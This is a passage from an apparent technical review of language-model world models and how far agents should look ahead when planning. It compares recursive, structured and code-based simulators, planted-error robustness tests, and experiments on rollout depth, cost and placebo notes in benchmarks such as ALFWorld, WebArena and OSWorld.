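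In the last pair, the recursive model fell from 92.2 at one week to 72.2 at ten weeks. The structured model, which does not use recursion, fell from 92.8 to 76.8, about four-fifths as much. Feedback may not explain all of the difference, because the recursive model also writes out a new state at every step, while the structured model writes only the changes.

Better training helped about as much, raising the average of the structured model in that pair from 84.9 to 87.4. The new training also rewarded the model for writing states that led to better predictions than the raw history did, and for predicting accurately after every action instead of only the last. Direct prediction can't use the reward for intermediate steps because it has no intermediate states to score.

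Changing the prompt made very little difference. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2, with no extra training, to predict recursively, directly and in the structured way, and it averaged 79.5, 79.2 and 80.2 respectively.

Recursion may matter more in other settings. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which builds world models for quadrotor drones, divides the error of a recursive rollout by the error of predictions made from true states. For the baseline model, this ratio rose above two. But predictions made from true states also use fresh observations, so the ratio includes error from missing information as well as error from feeding predictions back into the model.

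### Planting a false fact

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of a deliberate error. They took the written states of 67 CEO-Bench companies and added to each a false claim that the company was losing $5,000 a week for outside reasons. They kept the agent's actions the same and compared each model's score with and without the claim.

The recursive model lost 11.1 points on average and the fully trained structured model lost 1.7. A false claim about the delay in the company's service, which does not affect the score, did almost no harm to either model. The models were therefore reacting to the claim's content, not just to the presence of an extra line.

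Most of the recursive model's loss appeared before it had used any of its own predictions as input. It lost 8.0 points at one week, after a single prediction, and between 8.5 and 13.6 points at longer horizons. The structured model lost 3.0 points at one week and 0.1 at ten. Recursion may explain why the recursive model's loss persisted, but it can't explain why that loss was so much larger than the structured model's at one week.

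That first loss is also surprisingly large. For a company with $800,000 in cash, a model that accepted the claim and subtracted the money would lose about 0.2 points after one week and 1.6 after ten. Unless the companies had very little cash, the claim must also have distorted the recursive model's other predictions.

Training again accounts for part of the difference. The structured model lost 5.4 points when it had only learned to imitate examples written by GPT-5.2, and 1.7 after its later training. A small loss also isn't always a good sign, because a model that ignores a false cash drain might ignore a real one too. The experiment included no true claims to check this.

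### Whether predictions depend on the actions

An agent uses a simulator to compare actions, so the predictions have to depend on the action. If a simulator ignores the proposed command and always predicts a tidy folder and a finished task, deleting report.txt and deleting an old log file get the same rollout and the same score. The agent can then only choose between them arbitrarily, however convincing the predicted text is.

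Such a simulator can still be accurate on average if most actions change little. Training on recordings of skilled behaviour can produce one. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that an expert tends to do the same thing in the same situation, so a model can learn what usually happens next without learning what the action contributed. In its experiments, swapping in other actions while keeping the state fixed changed the predictions less in regions where the expert's goal had biased the data. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, argue that the usual tests of robot world models miss this problem because they measure how clear the predicted images are or how often the robot succeeds, and neither shows whether the model would be right about a different action.

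Wang and colleagues tested whether models use the actions they are given, using 60 simulated companies. They continued each company's history for ten weeks in three ways: spending heavily to grow, cutting costs, and carrying on without special instructions. Each model saw the shared history and the actions from one plan, then predicted where the company would end up. If a model uses the actions, its prediction should be closer to the outcome of that plan than to the outcomes of the other two.

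Counting how often that happened wasn't useful, because every model succeeded 57% to 65% of the time, even Chronos-2, a forecasting model that ignored the actions and made the same forecast for all three plans. When two plans lead to nearly the same outcome, any forecast close to both counts as a success. So Wang and colleagues measured how much closer each prediction was to its own plan's outcome and subtracted the figure for Chronos-2.

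The structured model beat Chronos-2 by 2.4 points for the median company. The two models that predicted from the raw history saw the actions but did worse than Chronos-2, by 4.0 points for recursion and 3.6 for direct prediction. Versions of the structured model trained without the reward for intermediate predictions did no better than Chronos-2, so listing the changes in one call was not enough to make the predictions depend on the actions.

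One company, with $811,000 in cash at the start, shows what the difference means for a choice between plans.

| Plan | True cash after ten weeks | Structured model | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | $806,608 | $805,080 | $849,645 |
| Spend heavily to grow | $250,289 | $595,300 | $849,645 |
| Cut costs | $807,803 | $806,103 | $849,645 |

The structured model ranked the three plans correctly, although it predicted $345,000 too much for the fast-growing company. Chronos-2 was off by only about 5% on two of the plans, but an agent couldn't use its forecasts to choose among the three.

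This was a hand-picked example, and the overall effect was small. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave the structured model the actions from a different plan and scored its prediction against the original outcome. The score dropped by only 0.6 points on average, and for most companies the swap often made no difference. They also didn't test whether an agent makes better decisions with the structured model, so the evidence for it is still limited to prediction scores.

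### Writing the rules as code

In structured prediction, a program stores the state, but the language model still predicts what changes. If the model writes the environment's rules as code before the rollout begins, a program can compute the changes too. Any mistakes are then in the code from the start, where a developer can look for them.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary recursive prediction in three small simulated worlds: a software team's unfinished work and bugs, a shared orchard, and a triage queue. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model running on a laptop received each world's rules in plain language. It either wrote a program to simulate the world or predicted each next state itself, and the researchers checked 20-step rollouts against the true results.

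| World | Exact rollouts, code | Exact rollouts, language model | Language model's first error, average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 11.2 |
| Triage | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.0 |
| Software team | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.4 |

The language model's results roughly match the geometric rule. Its first error came at step 11.2 on average, which implies an error rate of roughly 9% per step and about a 15% chance of getting all twenty steps right. It is therefore unsurprising that none of the eight rollouts was perfect. A stronger model should complete more steps before its first error.

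The result for code, 24 successes out of 24, is weaker evidence than it seems because the language model wrote only one program for each of the three worlds. A correct program gets every rollout right, so the 24 successes amount to three correct programs out of three.

Schwoebel and colleagues also had an agent plan with each simulator in the software world. Planning three steps ahead with the code earned 7.5 points, the same as planning with the real rules. Planning two steps ahead with the language model's predictions earned 0.0, less than a simple fixed strategy with no lookahead (5.0) or random actions (3.8). Formatting problems may explain some of that failure, because the planner treated any reply it couldn't read as a prediction that nothing changes.

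Code became less accurate as the number of interacting rules grew. With four rules, the 7-billion-parameter model's programs got every test case right. Accuracy fell to 53% with eight rules, 25% with twelve and 15% with sixteen. The three main worlds, which Schwoebel and colleagues wrote by hand, are all below the level of complexity at which code stopped working well. Schwoebel and colleagues also built OpenWorld, the software framework that the experiments showcase.

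The programs also depended on the model having the written rules. When it saw only recordings of random play in the software world, its program got 43% of the test cases right, compared with 100% with the rules. Two larger models from other families did no better. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, because random play rarely builds up enough technical debt to show how debt causes bugs. In a further test, choosing actions that would distinguish between the possible rules identified all five hidden rules, while random play never resolved two of them.

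"Verified" in the title means only that a program runs and doesn't break conditions the developer has declared, such as a count never going below zero. When a weaker 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, every program passed these checks, but none was fully correct. If the written rules are wrong, a program that follows them faithfully will be wrong in the same way at every step.

Comparing several programs can catch some of these mistakes. Across 30 stored programs, Schwoebel and colleagues found that disagreement with the majority identified every error with no false alarms. The comparison fails if every program misreads an ambiguous rule in the same way.

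### Programs that pass their tests and still mislead

Other groups have tested code world models on harder problems. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program for each of ten games, four of them invented for the study. Gemini received the rules and five recorded matches of each game, and revised the program until it reproduced the recordings or the budget ran out. A standard search algorithm then used the program to choose moves.

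In the five games with no hidden information, the programs were highly accurate, and agents using them played about as well as agents using the real rules. In four of the five games with hidden cards or offers, at least 98% of the programs' predictions on new games were correct. In the fifth, gin rummy, which has an elaborate scoring procedure, accuracy stayed below 80% even after 500 calls to the language model.

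The agents with code matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it chose its own moves, in nine of the ten games. Gin rummy was one of the nine, even though its program was poor, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to make a legal move. In Hand of War, an invented card game, the agent lost to Gemini even though its program was about 98% accurate.

A world model can have high accuracy even if it gets a decisive rule wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a small chess-like game. If neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Games between random players rarely last that long with unequal pieces, so the rule decides only 2.5% of them, but it decides about half of the games between competent players.

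A program without the rule can get a perfect score on a test of 40 random games, and it is right about more than 98% of the positions that a planner considers. Yet an agent using it won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, while two agents with the full rules each won about half.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from such a gap:

harm = c · (1 − r)^N

Here c is how much the missing rule hurts play, r is the chance that a random game reveals the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With r at 2.5%, a test of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time, and a test of 200 games misses it 0.6% of the time. If only one random game in 10,000 revealed the rule, a test of 200 games would miss it 98% of the time.

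More examples didn't fix the programs. When the written rules left out the tiebreak, models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family never worked it out from recorded games, even when the examples were chosen to show it. Better tests helped expose faults. In a game that Aguilar Martín designed to expose the problem, a faulty program passed 8,156 checks taken from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it was used for. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent player revealed the fault.

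This gap didn't appear in small games with complete rules, where every program that passed the test also worked in play. The danger is greatest when the rules are incomplete and the planner steers toward situations the test rarely covers.

A program can also fit single steps well but have the wrong structure. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) asked language models to write programs for simulated control tasks, including an arm with two joints. Programs written with six existing methods moved the fingertip as if it were a free-floating point, although its position depends on the angles of the joints. That can be nearly right for one small movement, but the error grows over a rollout, as it does with a learned model.

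Bai and Xiong tested 72 programs written with those methods and found that 27 couldn't rank actions at all because they failed to load, crashed or ignored the action. Bai and Xiong got better results by asking for six programs with different structures, fitting the numbers in each to recorded data, and choosing the one with the lowest error over five-step rollouts. With further revisions, their system succeeded in 91.8% of episodes, close to the 96.2% for a planner using the real simulator.

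For the arm, much of the difference came from one line of code that limited how far the elbow could bend. Two programs were almost identical, but only one had this line. Adding it to the other raised that program's success rate to that of the real simulator, and removing it from the first cut success to 82.8%. The line hardly affected measured error because the recordings rarely showed the elbow at its limit, but without it a planner could choose movements that the arm couldn't make.

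*PatchWorld* (2026) applies the approach to text environments, which are closer to the settings where language agents work. It has a language model write Python programs that simulate these environments based on recorded episodes, then repairs the programs wherever their predictions differ from the recordings. The finished program tracks an estimate of the environment's state and runs without further calls to the language model. Code still can't supply facts missing from the recordings and rules, such as which products WebShop has in stock.

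## Experiments that vary how far an agent looks ahead

To find out how far an agent should look ahead, an experimenter can vary the number of simulated steps while keeping the agent and its tasks the same, then count how many tasks the agent completes. Accuracy scores for rollouts don't measure this. Few researchers have run such experiments with language models. Many agents simulate only one step or a few, and the 2026 survey by Li and colleagues treats this shallow lookahead as a separate category.

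The web, desktop and household agents below that plan with rollouts all replan after every action, so a deeper rollout can help or harm only by changing the next action. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) addresses the separate question of how many actions an agent that calls software tools should commit to before it sees a real result.

### One step worked best on real websites

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer, their web-browsing agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose actions, simulate their results and score them. They compared it with GPT-4o acting without lookahead. On one benchmark, they could also compare it with a tree search that tries actions on the real site and resets the site to undo them.

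| Benchmark | Tasks | No lookahead | One simulated step | Tree search on the real site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |

Eleven extra tasks out of 100 could be luck, but the gains on the other two benchmarks make that less likely.

Gu and colleagues then tried rollouts of two and three steps on the same 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Both depths beat no lookahead but did worse than a single step, so their scores must lie between 26% and 37%. One step therefore solved at most ten more tasks than either deeper rollout. This is weak evidence that one step is better than two, and somewhat stronger evidence that the extra steps brought no large benefit.

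Gu and colleagues explain the scores by how WebDreamer's simulator proposes actions. The simulator has two parts. One describes what an action would change on the page, and the other uses that description to propose the next action. In the rollouts they examined, the second part tended to propose whatever action would be convenient for the task, even if the predicted page didn't offer it.

Suppose a user wants to buy an external disk, and the agent is choosing between the links "Office Products" and "Electronics". In a one-step rollout, the simulator predicts a page of paper and pens for the first link and a page of computers and accessories for the second, so the scorer can distinguish them. In a two-step rollout, the simulator then proposes clicking on an external disk in both cases. The page of paper and pens has no such disk, but the simulator describes the disk's product page anyway.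 Both rollouts end at the right product, so a scorer whose only ratings are "complete", "on track" and "incorrect" rates them the same.

This failure differs from a gradual loss of accuracy. The simulator may predict the page of paper and pens correctly, but the imagined agent then takes an action that isn't available on that page, and the simulator treats it as if it were possible, much as the prompted ALFWorld simulator did with the unsupported "put" command. The error also favours bad candidates, because it credits them with a success they could never have had. A good first action gains little, since it leads to a page where the convenient next step really exists and its score was already high.

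In another test, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer rate each candidate action directly. This did only slightly better than no lookahead. Chen and Chen, however, question whether the gains from one-step simulation come from prediction at all.

### Tutorials extended the useful depth

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) suspected that rollouts go wrong because the language model doesn't know how a particular program or website works. Their agent, R-WoM, searches a library of more than 30,000 tutorial passages from sources such as the LibreOffice help pages and GitLab's documentation. It adds the most relevant passages to the prompts for simulating and for scoring.

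They tested it on 87 tasks from OSWorld, which uses desktop applications, and 113 from WebArena, which uses copies of websites. They chose tasks that have tutorials, which favours their method. These are the success rates with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tutorials nor lookahead | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
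| Lookahead only (WebDreamer) | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Tutorials and lookahead (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On OSWorld, tutorials alone did not improve the agent's score, lookahead alone added about three points, and the two together added ten. On WebArena, the two together added slightly less than the sum of their separate gains.

Mei and colleagues then varied the horizon from one step to four. Without tutorials, success rose at first, levelled off and declined beyond two steps. With tutorials, success rose up to three steps and then fell, and was higher at every horizon than without them. They conclude that grounding makes longer rollouts more stable.

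The tutorials are a plausible cause, but the two agents also differed in other ways:

- WebDreamer alternates between predicting a state and proposing an action, with a separate call for each. R-WoM writes the whole rollout in one call, so the real starting observation stays in view.
- WebDreamer rates each rollout separately. R-WoM ranks the rollouts against each other, which helps when they all look fairly good. When Mei and colleagues gave R-WoM separate ratings instead, its success on OSWorld fell by between 2.4 and 2.9 points, depending on the model.
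- R-WoM's prompt allows the simulator to stop early if further predictions wouldn't be useful. A horizon of four is therefore a maximum for R-WoM, and some of its rollouts may be shorter.

Any of these could move the best depth from two to three. A cleaner experiment would run R-WoM at every depth with and without its tutorials. The best evidence that the tutorials help is that success rose further when a person picked the most relevant passage for each task.

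### Two tests that don't measure depth

Before building R-WoM, Mei and colleagues gave three models a set of short tests and found another reason to think that language models lose accuracy over long horizons.

| Model | Picks the true next state | Picks the more promising attempt | Writes a correct procedure | Writes a correct procedure, with tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 83.7% | 50% | 90% |
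| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 85.7% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 86.7% | 65% | 95% |

The tests in the second and fourth columns differ in much more than depth, so their results aren't simply accuracy at one step and accuracy over many steps. Mei and colleagues come close to reading them that way when they write that performance "rapidly degrades" in full-procedure planning.

In the next-state test, the model is given a page and an action and must pick the next page from two options. The wrong option is a similar-looking page from the same episode, and random guessing would score 50%. A model that can identify the right page 72% of the time and guesses otherwise would score 86%. By the same calculation, scores of 77% and 81% correspond to identifying the right page 54% and 62% of the time. These corrected figures are only four to seven points above the scores for writing a procedure,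 so most of the apparent drop could come from the format of the questions.

In the procedure test, the model writes a plan for a whole task, and a second language model judges whether the plan agrees with a tutorial. A plan is a list of actions, so the model doesn't have to predict any pages. The judge must reject a plan if any step covered by the tutorial has the wrong button name, location or method. A plan that would work by a different route could therefore fail, and a small error in a label counts the same as a nonsensical plan. Each model wrote only 40 plans, so each plan is worth 2.5 points.

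The large improvement with tutorials may also come from reading something close to the answer key, since the model receives retrieved tutorials and the judge checks its plan against a tutorial for the same task. The scores of 85% to 95% show that these models can find and follow instructions, which is useful in an agent, but not that a ten-step rollout becomes accurate. Testing that requires keeping the question the same while changing the distance, as in Wang and colleagues' fixed-target design.

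### Grounding in the agent's own experience

When an environment has no tutorial, an agent can write its own notes. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that extracts short facts after each episode, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. It keeps a fact only if the fact would have improved the simulator's predictions for that episode. The agent later includes these facts in the prompts it uses to propose actions, simulate them and estimate the value of the result. It searches a tree of possible futures to a set depth, such as three steps.

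The experiments compare some lookahead with none, because they include an agent that has the facts but doesn't search. Each score is the total reward over 300 steps.

| Agent | Frozen lake | Crafting game | ALFWorld task A | ALFWorld task B | ALFWorld task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither facts nor lookahead | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Facts only | 20.2 | 149.7 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
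| Facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |

On the frozen lake, nearly all the improvement came from knowing where the holes were, and the added gain from lookahead was well within the margin of error. Lookahead made no difference in the crafting game. It mattered most in ALFWorld, where the facts alone didn't reliably help. Holt and colleagues also report that lookahead without the facts could make the agent perform worse.

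*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces most predictions with stored records. Before the test, agents explore each website and store the result of every action. To look ahead, the agent retrieves the stored result of each action in turn. It multiplies the score of each path by (1 − U) for every step, where U is the uncertainty of that step. With an uncertainty of 10% per step, a three-step path keeps 73% of its score, so the agent discounts long paths unless their steps have low uncertainty.

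On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, the success rate rose from 47.9% for the basic agent to 57.4% with stored results and 63.0% for the full system. The full system added both a planner and multi-step lookahead, and Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the lookahead depth, so it's unclear how much looking further ahead contributed.

Stored pages can't drift the way generated ones do, but they can be out of date. In the file example, a stored listing of the folder would still include report.txt, because the explorers never deleted it. An agent that looked up the results of its four commands one by one could make the same mistake as the faulty simulator.

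### Choosing a depth for every decision

The right lookahead depth may change within a single task. An agent holding a tomato in front of the fridge may not need to simulate anything, while one choosing which room to search might. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) introduces an agent that picks a depth K before each action, from zero up to a maximum of three to eight steps, depending on the environment.

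The agent simulates one future, in which it follows its own usual choices for K steps, whereas WebDreamer compares several candidates. The agent then checks the result for progress or trouble and decides what to do. The simulator is Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on expert demonstrations and on the agent's own attempts.

In the simpler version of the method, a prompt asks the agent to choose K. In the trained version, a small added layer predicts K from the current state. Expert demonstrations show which action is best but not how far to look ahead, so Liu and colleagues had to construct labels for this layer. For every step of a demonstration, they chose the depth that maximises

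log p(a\* | s, rollout of k steps) − λ · k

Here a\* is the expert's action, s is the current state and p is the probability that the initial agent gives to a\* after reading the rollout. With the penalty λ at its published value of 0.2, a deeper rollout is chosen only if each extra step raises p by at least 22%. The agent then learns to imitate both the expert's actions and the chosen depths. Finally, it trains in the real environment with reinforcement learning, where its reward also falls with each simulated step.

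These labels may exaggerate the value of lookahead. Liu and colleagues made them by running the simulator on the expert's actions, so the rollout could reveal the action the agent was supposed to choose. In real use, the rollout follows the agent's own proposals, which may be wrong.

These are the results on 140 ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen3-8B as both agent and simulator.

| Without training the agent | Success | With training | Success |
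|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and acting, no lookahead | 19.3% | Imitation of experts | 70.7% |
| Tree search with a language-model simulator | 28.6% | Best imitation method with world knowledge | 82.1% |
| Choosing among several candidates, no simulator | 36.4% | Choosing among several candidates, no simulator | 78.1% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% | Imagine-then-Plan | 88.6% |

The methods that choose among candidates used about as much compute as Imagine-then-Plan, so comparing them tests whether the gain comes from extra computation alone. The version of Imagine-then-Plan without training led by five points, or seven tasks, which could be due to chance. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, it scored 19.9%, while tree search scored 27.1%.

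The ten-point lead in the trained version is more convincing, but an ablation makes it harder to interpret. Without the final stage of reinforcement learning, success fell from 88.6% to 71.4%, almost the same as plain imitation. Giving the agent learned depths and rollouts to read was therefore not enough. Reinforcement learning may have taught the agent when to use the simulator, as Liu and colleagues argue, but it also gave the agent more practice at the game. Two other methods that train with world models, adapted from agents that use images, reached 76.3% and 78.9%.

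Liu and colleagues also used the same depth for every decision. In ALFWorld, success peaked at three steps and fell at greater depths. The simulator's predictions became steadily less accurate over the same range, measured by how many separate facts in the predicted state were right. The agent did better with three steps than with one even though the third step was predicted less accurately, which is consistent with a trade-off between looking further ahead and having accurate predictions.

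The peak may come as early as three steps because the simulator in Imagine-then-Plan works from the current observation and has to predict parts of the environment the agent hasn't seen. Each further step is likely to require more of these predictions. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned ALFWorld simulator, which was almost perfect on single steps, had a full description of the house.

The adaptive agents did better than agents with any fixed depth and used fewer tokens. Liu and colleagues measure the computation spent on lookahead on a scale from 0 (no lookahead) to 1 (always simulating the maximum, which is five steps in ALFWorld). The prompted agent scored 0.25 and the trained one 0.21. If computation rises evenly with depth, that is slightly more than one simulated step per decision on average, well below the best fixed depth of three. Agents that picked their depth at random did worse and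 used more computation, so varying the depth isn't enough unless the agent has some sense of when depth matters.

Other agents have been poor judges of when to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could choose when to consult a world model, and those that consulted it more often succeeded less. This may be because harder tasks prompted more calls, but forcing agents to consult the world model before every action also lowered average performance on every agent task.

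### Learning from searches of the real game

In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided an unreliable simulator by using the real environment during training. They worked with two puzzle games. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together on a grid, and a new tile appears at random after each move. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck.

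Training has two stages. At each position, a search algorithm first plays out several continuations in the real game, including ones that end badly. A language model reads these continuations, compares them and picks a move, or backtracks if it has reached a bad position. With another prompt, a language model condenses the analysis into a short explanation of why the chosen move is better than the others. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then learns to write such explanations from the position alone. When it plays, it predicts the consequences of its moves in its reasoning instead of running a search.

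The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs an estimate of how good each position is. Yu and colleagues estimate this by playing M random games of up to T moves each from that position and averaging the discounted rewards. Random play is far from optimal, but it's fast. In the game 2048, more than 1,000 random games take under three seconds, while the language model takes three to six seconds to make a single move.

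| Model | 2048, average score | Sokoban, boxes placed per level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 721 | 0.39 |
| After learning from searches | 3,335 | 0.72 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 4,504 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 | 4,040 | 1.89 |

The small model overtook GPT-5 in the game 2048 but placed only half as many boxes as GPT-5 in Sokoban. Most of the improvement in 2048 carried over to a version with different tile values, where the score rose from 1,603 to 6,014. The gains in Sokoban were smaller when the researchers changed the commands or the map symbols.

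Yu and colleagues also varied T, the length of the random games. In the game 2048, they tried 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 moves, and performance levelled off at around 100 and dipped slightly at 1,000. In Sokoban, five moves worked better than 10 or 20. The random games take place in the real environment and only during training, so T isn't a depth of imagined lookahead.

The result is still useful here because rollouts in the real game contain no prediction errors. Longer rollouts did worse even so, which Yu and colleagues attribute to luck, since the more random moves a game contains, the less one can infer from its outcome about the starting position. A peak in a depth curve therefore doesn't prove that simulator errors are compounding. Language-model rollouts have a similar problem because their later steps depend on guesses about what the agent will do.

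### The cost of each extra step

Looking one step further ahead takes little extra computation in some designs and a great deal in others. In a design like WebDreamer's, each further step requires two more model calls for each rollout, one to propose an action and one to predict its result. With three candidate actions and one rollout for each, simulation and scoring take 6 calls at a depth of one, 12 at two and 18 at three. WebDreamer runs several rollouts per candidate, which multiplies these numbers.

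The number of model calls grows much faster if the agent considers several actions at every simulated step. With four actions, the example Holt and colleagues give, a full search takes 8 calls at a depth of one, 40 at two and 168 at three, though storing repeated results saves some of them. By contrast, R-WoM writes a whole rollout in one call, so an extra step only makes the output longer.

Looking ahead even one step adds noticeable time. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o took 68 to 88 seconds per task without lookahead and 179 to 234 seconds with WebDreamer's one-step lookahead. The search on real sites took 749 to 972 seconds. The trained version of Imagine-then-Plan takes a median of 14.2 seconds per decision, and simulation typically accounts for about 8 of them.

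Mei and colleagues compared success and token use on OSWorld with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent | Success | Input tokens, relative to no lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 59.1% | 1.0 |
| Tutorials only | 60.4% | 1.1 |
| WebDreamer | 62.1% | 7.0 |
| R-WoM | 67.8% | 2.3 |
| R-WoM, simulating only when needed | 66.4% | 1.1 |

The version in the last row considers several actions only when the agent is unsure, and skips the simulation if those actions are equivalent. It used the simulator about 84% less often and scored 1.5 points lower, a difference of roughly one task. Most of the simulations were apparently unnecessary for this agent. With a fixed budget, choosing when to simulate would probably help more than adding a step to every rollout.

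### The best depths compared

Here are the best fixed depths from the experiments in which a language model simulated the future and the researchers measured task success.

| Study | Simulator | Environment | Grounding | Depths tested | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Real websites | None | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Mei and colleagues, WebDreamer | Model not specified | Desktop applications and copies of websites | None | 1 to 4 | About 2 |
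| Mei and colleagues, R-WoM | Model not specified | Desktop applications and copies of websites | Retrieved tutorials | 1 to 4 | About 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld household tasks | Training on recorded steps | Up to 5 | 3 |

The best depths are all between one and three steps, and they are greater where the simulator had tutorials or training on the environment. But the studies also differ in model, tasks and scorer, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from this grounding. Steps also vary in size, since one click can load a new web page while a household command may only open a drawer.

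Planners that use other kinds of simulator also tend to have a best depth. *Hierarchical 3D Scene Graph Construction and Belief-based Planning for Semantic Navigation* (2026) tested horizons from zero to five steps for a simulated robot searching a home for an object, using a map of the home's rooms and objects as the simulator. Long horizons could make the search worse, and the best horizon was shorter with a more detailed map because that map's errors built up faster. On four simulated control tasks, *HaM-World* worked best when planning 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its reward fell on three of the tasks, by 9% to 86%, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation as at its usual horizon of six.

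The language-model results come from models that newer ones have surpassed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025. Mei and colleagues ran their main comparisons on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They later added Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 but did not vary the lookahead depth for them. R-WoM still beat no lookahead by 8.7 points with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 10.1 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so lookahead with tutorials remained useful as the underlying model improved.

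*Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) tests longer horizons. It trains a planner for phone and computer tasks to forecast a set number of future steps. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, success rose as this number increased but dropped noticeably beyond ten. The number counts the steps forecast during training, not the steps simulated before each action, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in the table. They do suggest that training a model to forecast may make longer horizons useful.

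A stronger model should make its first error later, which favours deeper rollouts. But the same model usually also scores the rollouts, and in the theoretical bound a better terminal value estimate shortens the best horizon. The best depth for current models could therefore be more or less than three steps, depending on whether simulation or scoring has improved more.

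## Comparing imagined outcomes with true outcomes and placebos

Most experiments compare an agent that has lookahead with one that doesn't, so they can't confirm that accurate predictions are why lookahead helps an agent complete more tasks. Removing the predictions also removes a piece of text about each candidate action, and that text might help even if it were false. To separate these effects, an experimenter can replace each prediction with the true outcome or with a placebo, which can be filler or a prediction for another action.

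### The same planner with different notes

Chen and Chen did this in ALFWorld with a planner modelled on WebDreamer. At each decision, the planner has four candidate actions and a short note about each, and Chen and Chen changed only the notes. A scorer reads the task, the recent history, one action and its note, then rates that action from 1 to 9.

The experiment used 1,590 decisions from 267 games. The candidates at each decision were the best action, two other valid actions, and one action that was impossible at that moment, such as taking a cup from a shelf the agent had left. An exact planning program with access to every object's location calculated the fewest steps still needed after each candidate. A choice counts as correct if no other candidate leaves fewer steps. Random choices would be correct about 26% of the time.

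The test used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each generated its own predictions and scored the candidates itself. The first row of the table gives the share of correct choices without notes, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Note about each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic filler of the same length as the prediction | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
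| What the action is meant to achieve | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| The model's prediction for a different candidate | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True outcome, newly visible objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True outcome of a different candidate | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True outcome with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

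True outcomes helped all three models, while their own predictions made almost no difference. Notes about the wrong candidate and notes with success and failure swapped both led to much worse choices, so the notes did affect what the scorers chose.

Chen and Chen attribute the missing benefit to imagined outcomes that don't show when an action can't be carried out. In one game, Llama-8B had to examine a CD under a lamp and was standing at the bin that held the CD. Without notes, it gave its highest score, 7.34, to the correct move, picking up the CD. It gave 6.82 to walking to the bin, which was useless because it was already there. Its prediction for that move described arriving at the bin and seeing the CD. Adding this prediction as a note raised the move's score to 7.47 and made it the top choice. With the game's real response, "Nothing happens", as the note, the score fell to 5.04.

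Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B did so for 25% and 27%, but their better predictions were mostly redundant. They identified the action as impossible in more than 80% of the decisions where the scorer already ranked it last, and in 62% of the decisions where it did not.

Predictions did help when they contained knowledge the scorer lacked. Notes written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points. The same notes didn't help Gemma-31B, which already had about as much knowledge. Llama-8B's optimistic notes lowered the accuracy of both larger models.

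The gain from true outcomes overstates what a better simulator could achieve. Much of it came from revealing objects the agent had no information about, such as those on a shelf it hadn't visited. With those objects hidden, true outcomes added only about 2.5 points for the two larger models. That is a better estimate of what they would gain from a simulator that contained all the game's rules but not the locations of objects.

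### Wrong predictions that helped over whole games

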